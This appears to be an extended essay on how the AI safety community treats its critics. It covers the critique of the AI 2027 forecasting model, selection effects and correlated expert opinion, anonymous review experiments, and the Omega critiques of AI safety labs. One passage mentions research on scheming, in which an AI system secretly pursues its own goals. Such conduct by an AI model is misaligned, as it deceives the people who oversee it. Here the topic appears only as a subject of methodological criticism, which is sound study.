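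In June 2025 a computational physicist who uses the pseudonym titotal published a critique of this model that was almost as long as the model's documentation. The group behind the Omega critiques of AI safety organisations also uses a pseudonym. titotal is not an AI expert and wrote the critique in spare time, but some of the AI 2027 team already knew titotal from online discussions. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published.

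The model relied on "time horizons", a measure developed by METR. An AI with a time horizon of one hour at 80 per cent reliability succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 to 45 per cent to a curve on which the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months, with each later doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

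4.5 + (4.5 × 0.9) + (4.5 × 0.9²) + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in less than four years, wherever it starts. When a Reddit user changed the model's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10 per cent as exact, even though it was one of the model's most influential numbers.

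titotal accepted that such a curve could work as an approximation over a short period. Lifland has defended the infinity itself. If an AI is better than people at everything, he argues, then it should succeed however long the task is, so the curve has to bend upwards eventually. The harder question is when. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of only a few months at that date.

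Another fault was in the model's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research. One forecaster guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made progress in algorithms between 3 and 30 per cent faster in 2022–2024. The model therefore set the current speed at about 1.1 times normal and let it rise as AI improved. But titotal ran the same formula backwards and found that it put the speed in 2022 far below 1, making progress in 2025 about 66 per cent faster than in 2022, which contradicted the estimate the formula was supposed to represent.

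titotal also discovered that the model had not produced a graph that the team used to illustrate its forecast. Lifland then compared the graph with actual runs of the model and agreed that it was unrepresentative.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty under an existing scheme for rewarding corrections. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and agreed that they had explained parts of the model badly. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and called their model the best available. At first they said the critique would not change their overall median much, but Lifland later edited this to say it plausibly would.

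They had not yet looked closely at the section on research speed-ups, and thought the model's treatment seemed reasonable. Lifland has since changed his mind. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), he said the old model had represented AI's contribution to AI research in an "erroneous way that was making things faster". titotal may not deserve all the credit for the correction, since Lifland said that someone called Peter Johnson had told him about problems with the model earlier, without writing a long post about them.

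Lifland moved further from titotal on the shape of the curve. He told AXRP that he had given faster-than-exponential growth a 45 per cent chance in the original model and now gave it about 90 per cent. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed disagreement over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, and they now prefer to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

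Part of the dispute was about tone. titotal had called the model "pretty bad" and objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Lifland accepted some of the technical points but thought titotal's critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting, and rejected nearly all its arguments on that subject. He believes an imperfect model is worth publishing because it shows where an estimate comes from and lets others improve it.

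Some readers were unsatisfied with the team's defence. One suspected that the forecasters had chosen the numbers to fit their intuitions, and thought the marketing had implied something more objective. This reader hesitated to say so, partly because even a minor criticism counts as an attack in a contest for status and might unfairly discredit the whole report. Lifland considered adding a prominent disclaimer that the forecast depended on personal judgment, but was reluctant because readers outside the rationalist community might conclude that it was useless. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning.

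### How the forecast has moved

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the two main forecasters first moved their estimates later. The table gives the date by which each thought there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI, which they now define as AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
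|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland changed his forecast by two years in July 2025 and attributed this partly to corrections to the model, so critics probably influenced the forecast. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

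The forecasts have since moved the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They roughly define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

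Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that other quantitative measures of AI were advancing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

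If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the original scenario will look impressive, but the original model will still be flawed because its formula for research speed-ups contradicted the forecasters' own estimate of the recent past. The November forecast also rests mainly on evidence that did not exist when titotal wrote.

Correcting a model can make its forecast worse. The December 2025 model assumed smaller speed-ups from AI than the old one, but by November 2026 the actual speed-up was larger than the new model had predicted. In the team's most aggressive model-based forecast from three months earlier, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4 per cent chance. One error in the old model may have partly cancelled out others.

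The outcome will still matter for judging titotal's wider views. titotal thought METR was right to fit only an ordinary exponential to so few data points. titotal calculated that extending that trend gave a superhuman coder in 2031 or 2035, depending on the forecaster's threshold, but did not endorse either date. titotal was also confident that AI could not set off runaway progress by improving software alone. If it does so in 2027, titotal will have been wrong about that, although the criticism of the model will still be correct.

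### Standing, target and type of objection

Of these critics, titotal had the least formal standing and got the clearest concessions, which would be surprising if people listened only to the famous. titotal could point to lines of code and equations that anyone with the right training could check, and Lifland could run the model himself to see whether the graph matched. Cremer and Kemp asked a field to reconsider its values and methods, and no calculation could show that they were right.

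The forecasters whom titotal criticised also responded differently to the two types of objection. They accepted many of the specific errors and rejected nearly everything titotal said about whether such forecasts were worth making. ConcernedEAs would see this as welcoming shallow criticism and resisting deep criticism. But Lifland gave reasons for publishing imperfect models, and he may have been right. Similarly, the funders who welcomed Cremer and Kemp's paper supported its publication but did not promise to change how they gave out money.

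The target's power over the critic probably mattered too. Cremer and Kemp's paper touched on funders their colleagues relied on, and colleagues tried to stop it. Garfinkel's target was far more famous than he was but, as far as the exchange shows, did not control his income. titotal wrote about AI as a hobby and under a pseudonym, so the AI 2027 team had little power to do harm. The team had also published its code and invited corrections, which most targets of criticism do not do.

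These differences overlap, so three cases cannot show which mattered most. None of the critics was quite in the position of a junior researcher who criticises the AI safety organisation or mentor they hope to work for, which is the situation that most worries people who hold the suppression view. Cremer and Kemp came closest, and they described the worst consequences.

### The critiques nobody published

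What happened to researchers who published critiques is a poor guide to what would have happened to those who stayed silent. Suppose ten researchers each have a good objection, and publishing would do 1 unit of damage to the first one's career, 2 to the second's, and so on up to 10. If they publish only when the damage is 3 units or less, three of them publish and suffer average damage of 2 units. The other seven would have suffered an average of 7. Anyone looking only at the published cases would conclude that critics have little to fear, even though those seven were right to keep quiet.

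The bias can also run the other way, because people remember critics who suffered or caused a scene and pay little attention to a critique that the target quietly accepts. Peter Johnson's corrections to the AI 2027 model would be almost unknown if Lifland had not mentioned them in an interview. They also show that an unpublished objection can still have an effect.

Gertler found no proven case of retaliation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The fear that deters other objections might also deter a victim from complaining publicly about a funder or employer. A funder can also reject an application without giving a reason, so the applicant may never know whether criticism affected the decision.

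But people who believe that fear suppresses objections cannot rely on hidden cases alone, because a claim that fits every possible record explains nothing. They need to predict something observable that would be different if researchers were not afraid.

Gertler's remark about people who have left the community suggests one such prediction. If fear is hiding many serious cases, some of them should come out, with names and documents, once the people involved have left and no longer need the field's money or approval. Gertler said he had not seen this happen, which counts somewhat against widespread retaliation. It is weaker evidence against retaliation by individual mentors, since people who leave may still need references or want to keep friends, and many will not care enough to reopen an old dispute.

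Researchers could also look for abandoned drafts by asking critics in confidence about critiques they had written and shelved, and separately asking reviewers about drafts they had seen that never came out. If the critics named 30 drafts, the reviewers named 20 and six were on both lists, the usual method for estimating hidden populations would give a total of 30 × 20 / 6 = 100. The method assumes that being on one list does not affect a draft's chance of being on the other. Drafts that their writers showed to nobody and would not admit to in a survey would break that assumption and make the estimate too low. The estimate would also exclude objections that were never drafted.

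Even a good estimate of how many drafts were abandoned would not show how many were abandoned out of fear. An author may give up because a friend found a mistake, mentioned how a funder might react, or did both.

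## What the field loses when objections go missing

People often treat a lack of objections to a claim as evidence that the claim is right. How good this evidence is depends on what would have happened if the claim were wrong. Suppose a newcomer to AI safety thinks a popular research agenda is as likely as not to have a serious flaw, and finds that nobody has objected to it. Suppose also that nobody objects to sound agendas, and that if this one had a flaw, there would be an 80 per cent chance of somebody noticing it and saying so in public. The chance that the agenda is flawed then falls from 50 per cent to

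(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

If self-censorship cuts the 80 per cent to 20 per cent, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent, so the newcomer learns very little from the silence. Someone who assumes that critics speak freely when they don't will end up far too confident.

Even a bare statement of disagreement would help, so the field loses evidence when critics keep quiet because they have no finished argument. Philip Trammell, an economist who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, explained why in an EA Forum comment on the agreement theorem, a result about rational people who start from the same assumptions. If such people regard each other as equally rational, merely learning that they disagree should make them revise their opinions.

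### How many opinions a consensus contains

Someone who defers may have no objection to withhold, but adds a name to the majority without adding much evidence. Statistics has a formula for how much evidence is left. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity and each is equally accurate alone. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. If each person's average squared error is v, the average squared error of the group's mean estimate is

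v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m people with unrelated errors it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 6.9. At 0.5, no number of experts can count as more than two.

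The same arithmetic supports listening to outsiders. Adding another 20 experts of the same kind raises the effective number from 1.90 to 1.95. Adding one outsider who is as accurate as a single expert, but whose errors are independent of theirs, raises it to 2.9. Even an outsider whose typical error is twice as large adds 0.25, about five times as much as the 20 extra experts, if readers weight everyone appropriately. So a critic can know much less than the experts and still be worth hearing. But outsiders' errors may not be independent either. If most beginners make the same few mistakes, as defenders of the filter view believe, then a hundred beginners also count as only a few opinions.

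Nobody has estimated ρ for AI safety. The researchers who scored proposals for Baig and colleagues barely agreed with each other, so their errors on unfamiliar proposals may be fairly independent. Their opinions on questions the community has discussed for years could be much more alike. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who worry about this in studies of scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close-knit community wrote most of the papers. They compare this work with ape language research 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. The team takes the risk of scheming seriously and wants it studied more rigorously.

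Opinions can lose their independence even when nobody is afraid or irrational. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. You are fourth, you draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds. Together with your own draw, that makes at least three reds and at most three blues, and the second announcement tips the balance slightly towards red. So you say "red", and so does everyone after you who reasons in the same way. The whole line can be wrong even if all the marbles drawn, counted together, would have given the right answer.

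In laboratory versions of this game, groups waste information much as the theory predicts. Some players ignore the others and announce what their own marbles suggest, which helps the players who come after them. An objection can be useful in the same way, even if the person raising it suspects that the majority is right. That is a good reason for researchers to report what they see separately from what they think after taking everyone else's views into account.

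Players in this game hear only each other's conclusions. Researchers on a forum also give reasons, which should make a mistaken consensus easier to overturn. In theory, a single strong enough piece of evidence will overturn one, but in an experiment Zollman cites, some players received evidence that should have been strong enough, and the group did not always change course.

Well-connected people can also have too much influence. In one family of models that Zollman reviews, people repeatedly average their own opinion with their neighbours', so they hear the same opinions again and again and treat them as new. They count the opinions of the best-connected people most often. Two experiments found this bias towards the first guesses of well-connected people. If everyone is equally reliable, a group does best when everyone has the same number of connections, but if some people are more reliable,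 it does best when they have more. The filter view therefore assumes that the best-connected people in AI safety are the more reliable ones.

### Who stays to discuss an argument

A community can also lose its critics because they get bored or unconvinced and leave. Trammell has described how this distorts the apparent balance of expert opinion. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument with five steps, and at each step 60 per cent of those still listening find it plausible enough to go on. The number who reach the end is

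1,000 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 78.

All 78 accept the conclusion. They are the only people who have studied the whole argument, so they can truthfully say that everyone who has engaged with it agrees. Yet if each step has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the conclusion has only about an 8 per cent chance of being true.

The 78 may still be right, since a sound argument that is long and strange could lose just as many people. But their unanimity is worthless as evidence, because it would appear whether or not the argument was sound. It would be more useful to know where the other 922 stopped and why. A neuroscientist probably tells us more by giving up at a claim about brains than at a claim about economics.

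Discussing estimates of AI risk in 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere thought that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, while no comparable community had worked on arguments against it. One of his fellow forecasters compared this with religion, where full-time Christian apologists far outnumber full-time critics of apologetics, so the apologists always seem to have an answer ready. Likewise, a person who hears the case for AI risk and puts the odds at one in a million is unlikely to spend a career arguing against it. Asked on the spot, that person may give weak reasons that the community has already rebutted, and nobody does the years of full-time work that might produce much better ones.

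The same forecaster conceded that biologists have long lists of answers to creationists, and the biologists are right. The selection effect removes only one reason for confidence, the impression that one's own side wins every debate.

Sempere also mistrusted the social setting. He had noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI, and he thought that removing people from their normal surroundings could make them believe many things, true or not. He considered estimates of 70 or 80 per cent for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes "probably just incorrect" and put the chance at around 10 per cent.

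A commenter who thought the risk was very high gave the fullest reply. The commenter said that people in the community look for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do, and that the field is old enough for both sides to have received a lot of work. Even if reasons to worry had received ten times as much, the commenter argued, the imbalance would matter less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because few important considerations would remain undiscovered. The commenter also saw stronger social pressure in the other direction, since most of society finds the idea absurd.

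The point about diminishing returns is a good one, but it assumes that both sides have searched thoroughly for arguments. The same commenter thought critics' efforts had been shallower, more suited to winning a casual argument or writing an editorial than to full-time research. If so, critics could still be far from the point where new arguments add little.

Some of Sempere's doubts have held up poorly. He gave only about a 40 per cent chance that building advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate implied. On timing, the people who stayed in the field were closer to the truth than the average person who left. This is compatible with Trammell's argument, but it shows that the argument can settle little by itself.

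Some people respond by deferring to the experts only in part. Another commenter found the arguments of researchers with high estimates persuasive, then lowered the result because of worries like Sempere's, and ended up near 5 per cent. The same commenter objected that experts who expect their estimates to be lowered have a reason to exaggerate. A third participant had not seen that happening, but suspected that many people say 5 per cent when they mean that they can't rule the danger out. If so, a cluster of estimates around 5 per cent is another case of agreement based on few independent opinions.

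### What outsiders publish after a star dies

All this shows that losing objectors could matter, but not that their objections were any good. Testing that requires a case where the obstacle is removed and the missing people appear. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of eminent biomedical researchers. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents eventually die.

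"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studies 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that one of them published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, it defines a small subfield of related articles, which software found from their keywords, titles and abstracts. It compares the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive, and checks that the two groups had followed the same course until the deaths.

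After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and after five years this increase fully made up for the decline. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily beginners. The increase was largest among papers that later attracted the most citations:

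| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are small enough to be due to chance. If the stars had mainly been keeping out weak work, we would expect the opposite pattern.

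The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought different ideas to them. They were more likely to use recent research, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield. They mostly did not overturn what the star had believed. In AI safety, they would be more like people who quietly started a new agenda than critics who attacked a famous researcher's.

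The stars do not seem to have blocked anyone deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, and only three had been journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter people. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent where the star's citations were above the group's median, compared with 4 per cent where they were below it. ConcernedEAs make a similar point about funders, whose good intentions do not stop applicants from drawing their own conclusions.

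A star scientist's colleagues may keep newcomers out of a subfield even after the star dies. Growth was 7 per cent in subfields whose researchers mostly wrote papers with one another, against 14 per cent elsewhere. It was also weaker where the star's collaborators held more of the funding. These differences are all in the same direction, but most are too uncertain to rely on. Azoulay told MIT News that the chance to set a field's agenda spurs scientists to do extraordinary work, but that those who succeed may then "discount ‘foreign’ ideas too quickly and for too long".

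It is harder to say whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Growth was largest in subfields where the star had been losing momentum, and the stars had undoubtedly contributed a great deal earlier. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality here, because a star's death frees some attention for other people.

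Azoulay and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions and warned against applying their results to other fields. They suggested gatekeeping may even help a young field, which AI safety is, by letting researchers build on shared assumptions. They also expected newcomers to enter more easily where people work alone or in small groups, and less easily where research needs expensive equipment. AI safety has both kinds of work, from forum arguments to experiments on the largest models.

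### Whether researchers can talk too much

If deference makes errors spread, a field might do better with less communication. Zollman tested this idea with a computer simulation in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007. In the simulation, scientists choose between two treatments. They know that the old one works half the time. The new one works slightly more often, but they don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse.

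In each round, every scientist uses the treatment they currently think is better on a fixed number of patients. They then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They learn nothing from the old treatment's results, because they already know how well it works. So if a run of bad luck leads everyone to give up on the new treatment, nobody collects more data on it and the mistake becomes permanent.

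In Zollman's simulations, poorly connected communities of scientists took longer to agree but were more often right. Early results can, by bad luck, make a better new treatment look worse, and when all scientists see each other's results, the whole community is exposed to the misleading ones at once. Those results spread more slowly when each scientist hears only from two neighbours, so a few people are likely to keep using the new treatment long enough to discover that it is better.

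In the 2016 preprint of *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers and found that poor communication helps only when the problem is very hard. Zollman had given the new treatment a success rate of 50.1 per cent. At that rate, with 1,000 patients, it will succeed fewer than 500 times in about 46 per cent of rounds, which makes it look worse than the old treatment. At 53 per cent, this happens in only about 3 per cent of rounds.

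For six scientists with 1,000 patients each, the sparse network's advantage shrank to about two percentage points at a success rate of 51 per cent and practically vanished at 53 per cent. It also shrank when each scientist collected more data, and it depended on the community being small. Outside this narrow range, less communication only slowed the scientists down.

Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out that a real community usually cannot tell whether it is in the range where the effect appears. Their preprint called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation", though their later published abstract omits that judgement. They accepted another of Zollman's findings, that a community does better if its members hold different opinions for a while. Zollman's own review now says there is no simple answer to whether more connections are good or bad. *Conformity in Scientific Networks*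 (2023) says that going along with others can even help, because it can be a rough way of pooling data that people gathered independently.

AI safety may well lie in the difficult range, because it has few researchers and because experiments on today's systems provide little evidence about much more capable ones. But Zollman's remedy slows consensus, and many people in the field think they have very little time. Collecting more data would help in every version of the model without slowing consensus.

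Zollman's communities are protected because somebody continues to test the unpopular option. The model is sometimes misread as a defence of keeping quiet, but a junior researcher who privately doubts the leading agenda, says nothing and works on it anyway contributes no evidence about the alternatives. A stubborn researcher who tells everybody about the doubts and then spends two years on a rival approach does contribute such evidence, even if the approach fails.

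### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Some critics say mechanistic interpretability is popular because of prestige. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the recent surge of interest in it "misguided". According to Transformer, he attributed the surge to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics who study language processing had embraced interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Saphra works on interpretability herself, so she was describing her own field's incentives, not dismissing it. Other language researchers complained that the newcomers took little part in mainstream academic conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods. If that is true, the field's insularity has led to duplicated work,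 which is probably a more common loss than a false consensus.

These claims are about why people chose interpretability, and they don't settle whether it works. Suppose 200 students take it up because one admired company and a few funders favour it. An onlooker can then learn little from their number beyond what the company and the funders think. But the company and the funders may have had good reasons. Anthropic's researchers can study models whose internals outsiders cannot access, and a grantmaker who backs a promising method will attract people to it whether or not anyone is chasing status. We would therefore expect a surge under either Hendrycks's explanation or the innocent one.

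When results disappoint, some researchers who follow the evidence should change direction, while those who follow prestige should carry on until somebody prestigious stops. Around the end of 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, as Transformer reported. The announcement fits either account, because a leading laboratory publicly reduced its commitment to a popular agenda, as we would expect if the field corrects itself, but DeepMind is also one of the most prestigious places in the field. The retreat was also only partial, and interpretability research has continued at other companies through 2026.

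The order in which people change their minds would be more informative. If independent researchers and small groups started leaving the subject before DeepMind did, for reasons they could state, that would suggest they were judging the work for themselves. If most of them left in the months afterwards and gave DeepMind as the reason, the agenda would have lost its followers the same way Hendrycks thinks it gained them. Grant applications and the projects MATS trainees choose each year would show which of these happened, and the funders and MATS already have those records.

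## Anonymous criticism and anonymous review

If people judge objections partly by who makes them, hiding names is one remedy. Journals can hide authors' names from reviewers, so that they read an unknown author's paper the same way as a famous author's. Conferences can hide reviewers' names from one another, so that a student can contradict a professor without either of them knowing it. Critics can hide their names from the public to avoid losing jobs, grants or friends. The best evidence on anonymous review comes from physics journals and a general AI conference. AI safety has some evidence of its own on anonymous public criticism, mainly from two posts in 2023 and the arguments that followed.

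### Hiding authors from reviewers

Huber and colleagues showed that a Nobel laureate's name can help a paper considerably, but removing names takes a lot of work. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) describes the experience of IOP Publishing, which handles about a tenth of all submissions in the physical sciences. At its journals that required anonymity, about half of the manuscripts arrived with some clue to the author's identity. The company estimated that enforcing the rule fully would take another 1,878 hours of editors' time a year.

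Between November 2020 and December 2021, IOP's 57 journals began encouraging authors to anonymise their papers, but did not check whether they had. The journals switched at different times, so Smirnova and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. They examined 156,015 submissions and grouped them by how often other researchers had cited the first author.

| First author's citations | Change in positive reviews | Change in acceptances |
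|---|---|---|
| None | +2.4% | +5.6% |
| 1 to 100 | −1.8% | −4.6% |
| More than 100 | −1% (could be chance) | −2.2% (could be chance) |

The gains for unknown authors look small partly because they are averages that include everyone who ignored the request to hide their names. If a third of uncited authors had hidden their names and only they had benefited, a 5.6 per cent average gain would mean an average of about 17 per cent for that third. The study does not show whether the journals ended up publishing better papers.

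Voluntary anonymity could also fail to protect the authors who choose it. If famous authors keep their names on, reviewers may assume that anyone who hides theirs is little known. When 25 Nature journals offered authors the choice, only 12 per cent chose anonymity. The share was 13 per cent at the least prestigious institutions and 4 per cent at the most prestigious. The journals accepted 25 per cent of the anonymous papers and 44 per cent of the others, though the two groups may have differed in quality. At IOP, 19 per cent of the most-cited authors hid their names, enough to make a missing name a weaker sign that an author is little known. But the IOP study ended in February 2022, when some journals had been running the policy for only a few months.

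On LessWrong, where posts normally carry a username, a critic who hid theirs would stand out. The site could instead hide the author of every new post for a day or so, while the early votes come in. Readers would then lose a clue that helps them decide what to read, and defenders of the filter view would reasonably object. Regular readers would also recognise many authors from their topics and opinions.

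### Hiding reviewers from one another

In 2022, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether junior researchers say less around senior ones. Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other in Peer Review Discussions*. Each paper usually had three or four reviewers, who wrote separate reviews and then discussed the paper in writing on a forum. They never saw the authors' names.

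The experimenters randomly divided the papers and the reviewers into two groups. In one group, reviewers could see each other's names during the discussion, and in the other they could not. The organiser in charge of each paper, called a meta-reviewer, saw the reviewers' names in both groups. Reviewers knew they were in an experiment on anonymity but not what it was measuring. After withdrawals, the group with names had 310 papers and the group without had 322, with 289 reviewers in each. The experimenters counted students and postdocs as junior, and professors and professional researchers as senior.

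To measure influence, Rastogi and colleagues took the papers with at least one junior and one senior reviewer, 242 in each group, and identified the reviewer whose score before the discussion was closest to the final decision. This was the reviewer who had given the highest score to an accepted paper or the lowest score to a rejected one.

| Outcome | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's score | 50% | 40% |
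| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's score | 25% | 29% |
| Tie between senior and junior | 25% | 31% |
| Posts per paper by each junior reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Posts per paper by each senior reviewer | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Senior reviewers had more influence when the others knew who they were. If names had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.04), so the result is suggestive but not conclusive, especially as the experimenters tested several questions. The measured increase was from 40 to 50 per cent, but the true increase could plausibly be anything from 2 to 20 points. Senior people also held slightly more of the reviewing assignments in the group with names (63 per cent compared with 60), which could explain a few of those points.

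Surprisingly, junior reviewers posted just as often whether or not others could see their names. If fear of senior colleagues had kept them quiet, they should have posted more when anonymous. Senior reviewers did post more when anonymous, which Rastogi and colleagues do not explain. Perhaps senior reviewers argue less under their own names because their reputations already make others more likely to agree, or perhaps they worry more than junior reviewers do about being seen to be wrong.

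The experiment's result is evidence against the claim that junior researchers are generally silent, but it isn't decisive. On a rough calculation, the experiment could have missed a fall of up to a fifth in junior reviewers' posts. It also counted posts without recording what they argued, so a student might have posted as often but disagreed more gently. Each reviewer had already submitted an independent review and was expected by the conference to discuss it, whereas someone deciding whether to criticise a mentor's research agenda has no duty to speak.

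The results better fit a different complaint, that junior people do speak but others give their views less weight once they know who they are. This would help explain why people can sincerely describe a community as open to objections while its newcomers feel ignored. It also suggests that urging junior researchers to be braver would not be enough, because others would still discount what they said.

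Respondents to the conference's survey rated several considerations for deciding whether to hide reviewers' names, and gave the highest rating to making people, especially junior ones, feel safe to express opinions. But reviewers who had seen names reported feeling slightly more comfortable expressing opinions than those who had not (4.10 compared with 3.85 out of 5), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 23 per cent of reviewers answered, and the most intimidated may not have been among them.

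Hiding names did not make people ruder. A language model rated the politeness of the posts at 3.73 out of 5 without names and 3.71 with them. Twelve of 167 survey respondents said they had seen dishonest behaviour because reviewers knew each other's identities, nearly all of it at other conferences. Some reviewers, for example, had given other reviewers' names to the authors, who then pressed for a better review. Some respondents also said that well-known researchers reveal who they are in anonymous discussions to get their way, so someone needs to enforce a rule against showing names.

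Anonymous reviewers can still influence one another. In an earlier experiment that Rastogi and colleagues recount, reviewers saw scores from fictitious people and changed their own 47 per cent of the time. They lowered high scores far more often than they raised low ones, which suggests that an unfavourable opinion can influence reviewers even when it doesn't come from someone famous.

AI safety funders could easily copy the UAI design. Several people often assess the same grant application, and a funder could collect their scores separately and hide their names from one another until they had finished discussing it. But hiding names would achieve little in a team of five who know each other well.

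### The Omega critiques

In 2023, two people using the name Omega began a series on the EA Forum called *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They chose organisations that had received more than $10 million a year and little outside evaluation. They wanted to sign their work but thought this would be "professionally unwise". They argued that insiders discuss the organisations' faults in private, so newcomers do not hear about them and choose employers by fame and funding.

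Omega first criticised Redwood Research, which had received about $21 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The post described Redwood's output as underwhelming for the money and said Redwood had too few experienced machine-learning researchers. It also listed close ties between Redwood and its funder: one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and many Open Philanthropy staff worked in an office that Redwood ran.

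Readers could check and debate most of this without knowing who Omega was, and much of the response was about substance. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied under his own name that Omega's way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but had been too slow to abandon failing approaches. He also defended one of Redwood's leaders as a researcher, and some of the post's contributors changed their minds about that person. Omega agreed with part of his criticism and promised to make the post clearer.

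The claims about Redwood's working culture were harder to assess because they came from conversations with current and former staff and people who used the office, and Omega withheld details that might identify them. Soon after publication, Omega removed a complaint about unwanted flirting because the person who had supplied it said the incident had happened elsewhere, which readers could not have discovered themselves.

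Omega's second post was about Conjecture, a London start-up with about $10 million from investors. Omega called most of Conjecture's published research low quality, advised most people to work elsewhere, and alleged that the company described itself differently to investors and to the AI safety community. Omega said it could not give details of some incidents because its sources had asked for confidentiality.

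Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and complained that it could not answer accusations that lacked details. The company also suspected that the authors had used its confidential discussions with funders in August 2022, either through a leak or because one of them had taken part. Omega replied that more than 90 per cent of the post came from public information and the authors' own impressions, but removed one passage and some growth figures that might have come from those discussions. The suspicion mattered because someone who had helped decide whether to fund Conjecture might be well informed about it but also biased, and readers could not find out whether any of the authors had been involved in that decision.

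Omega's rules made this worse. The authors named sources who agreed to be named, but they often could not cite themselves because describing what they had seen might have identified them. A reader who saw three complaints could not always tell whether they came from three people or from one of the authors. The first post called one author a senior technical researcher and the other junior, but a later introduction described the second as a non-technical person with experience in the effective altruism community. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as loose wording or a change in the group.

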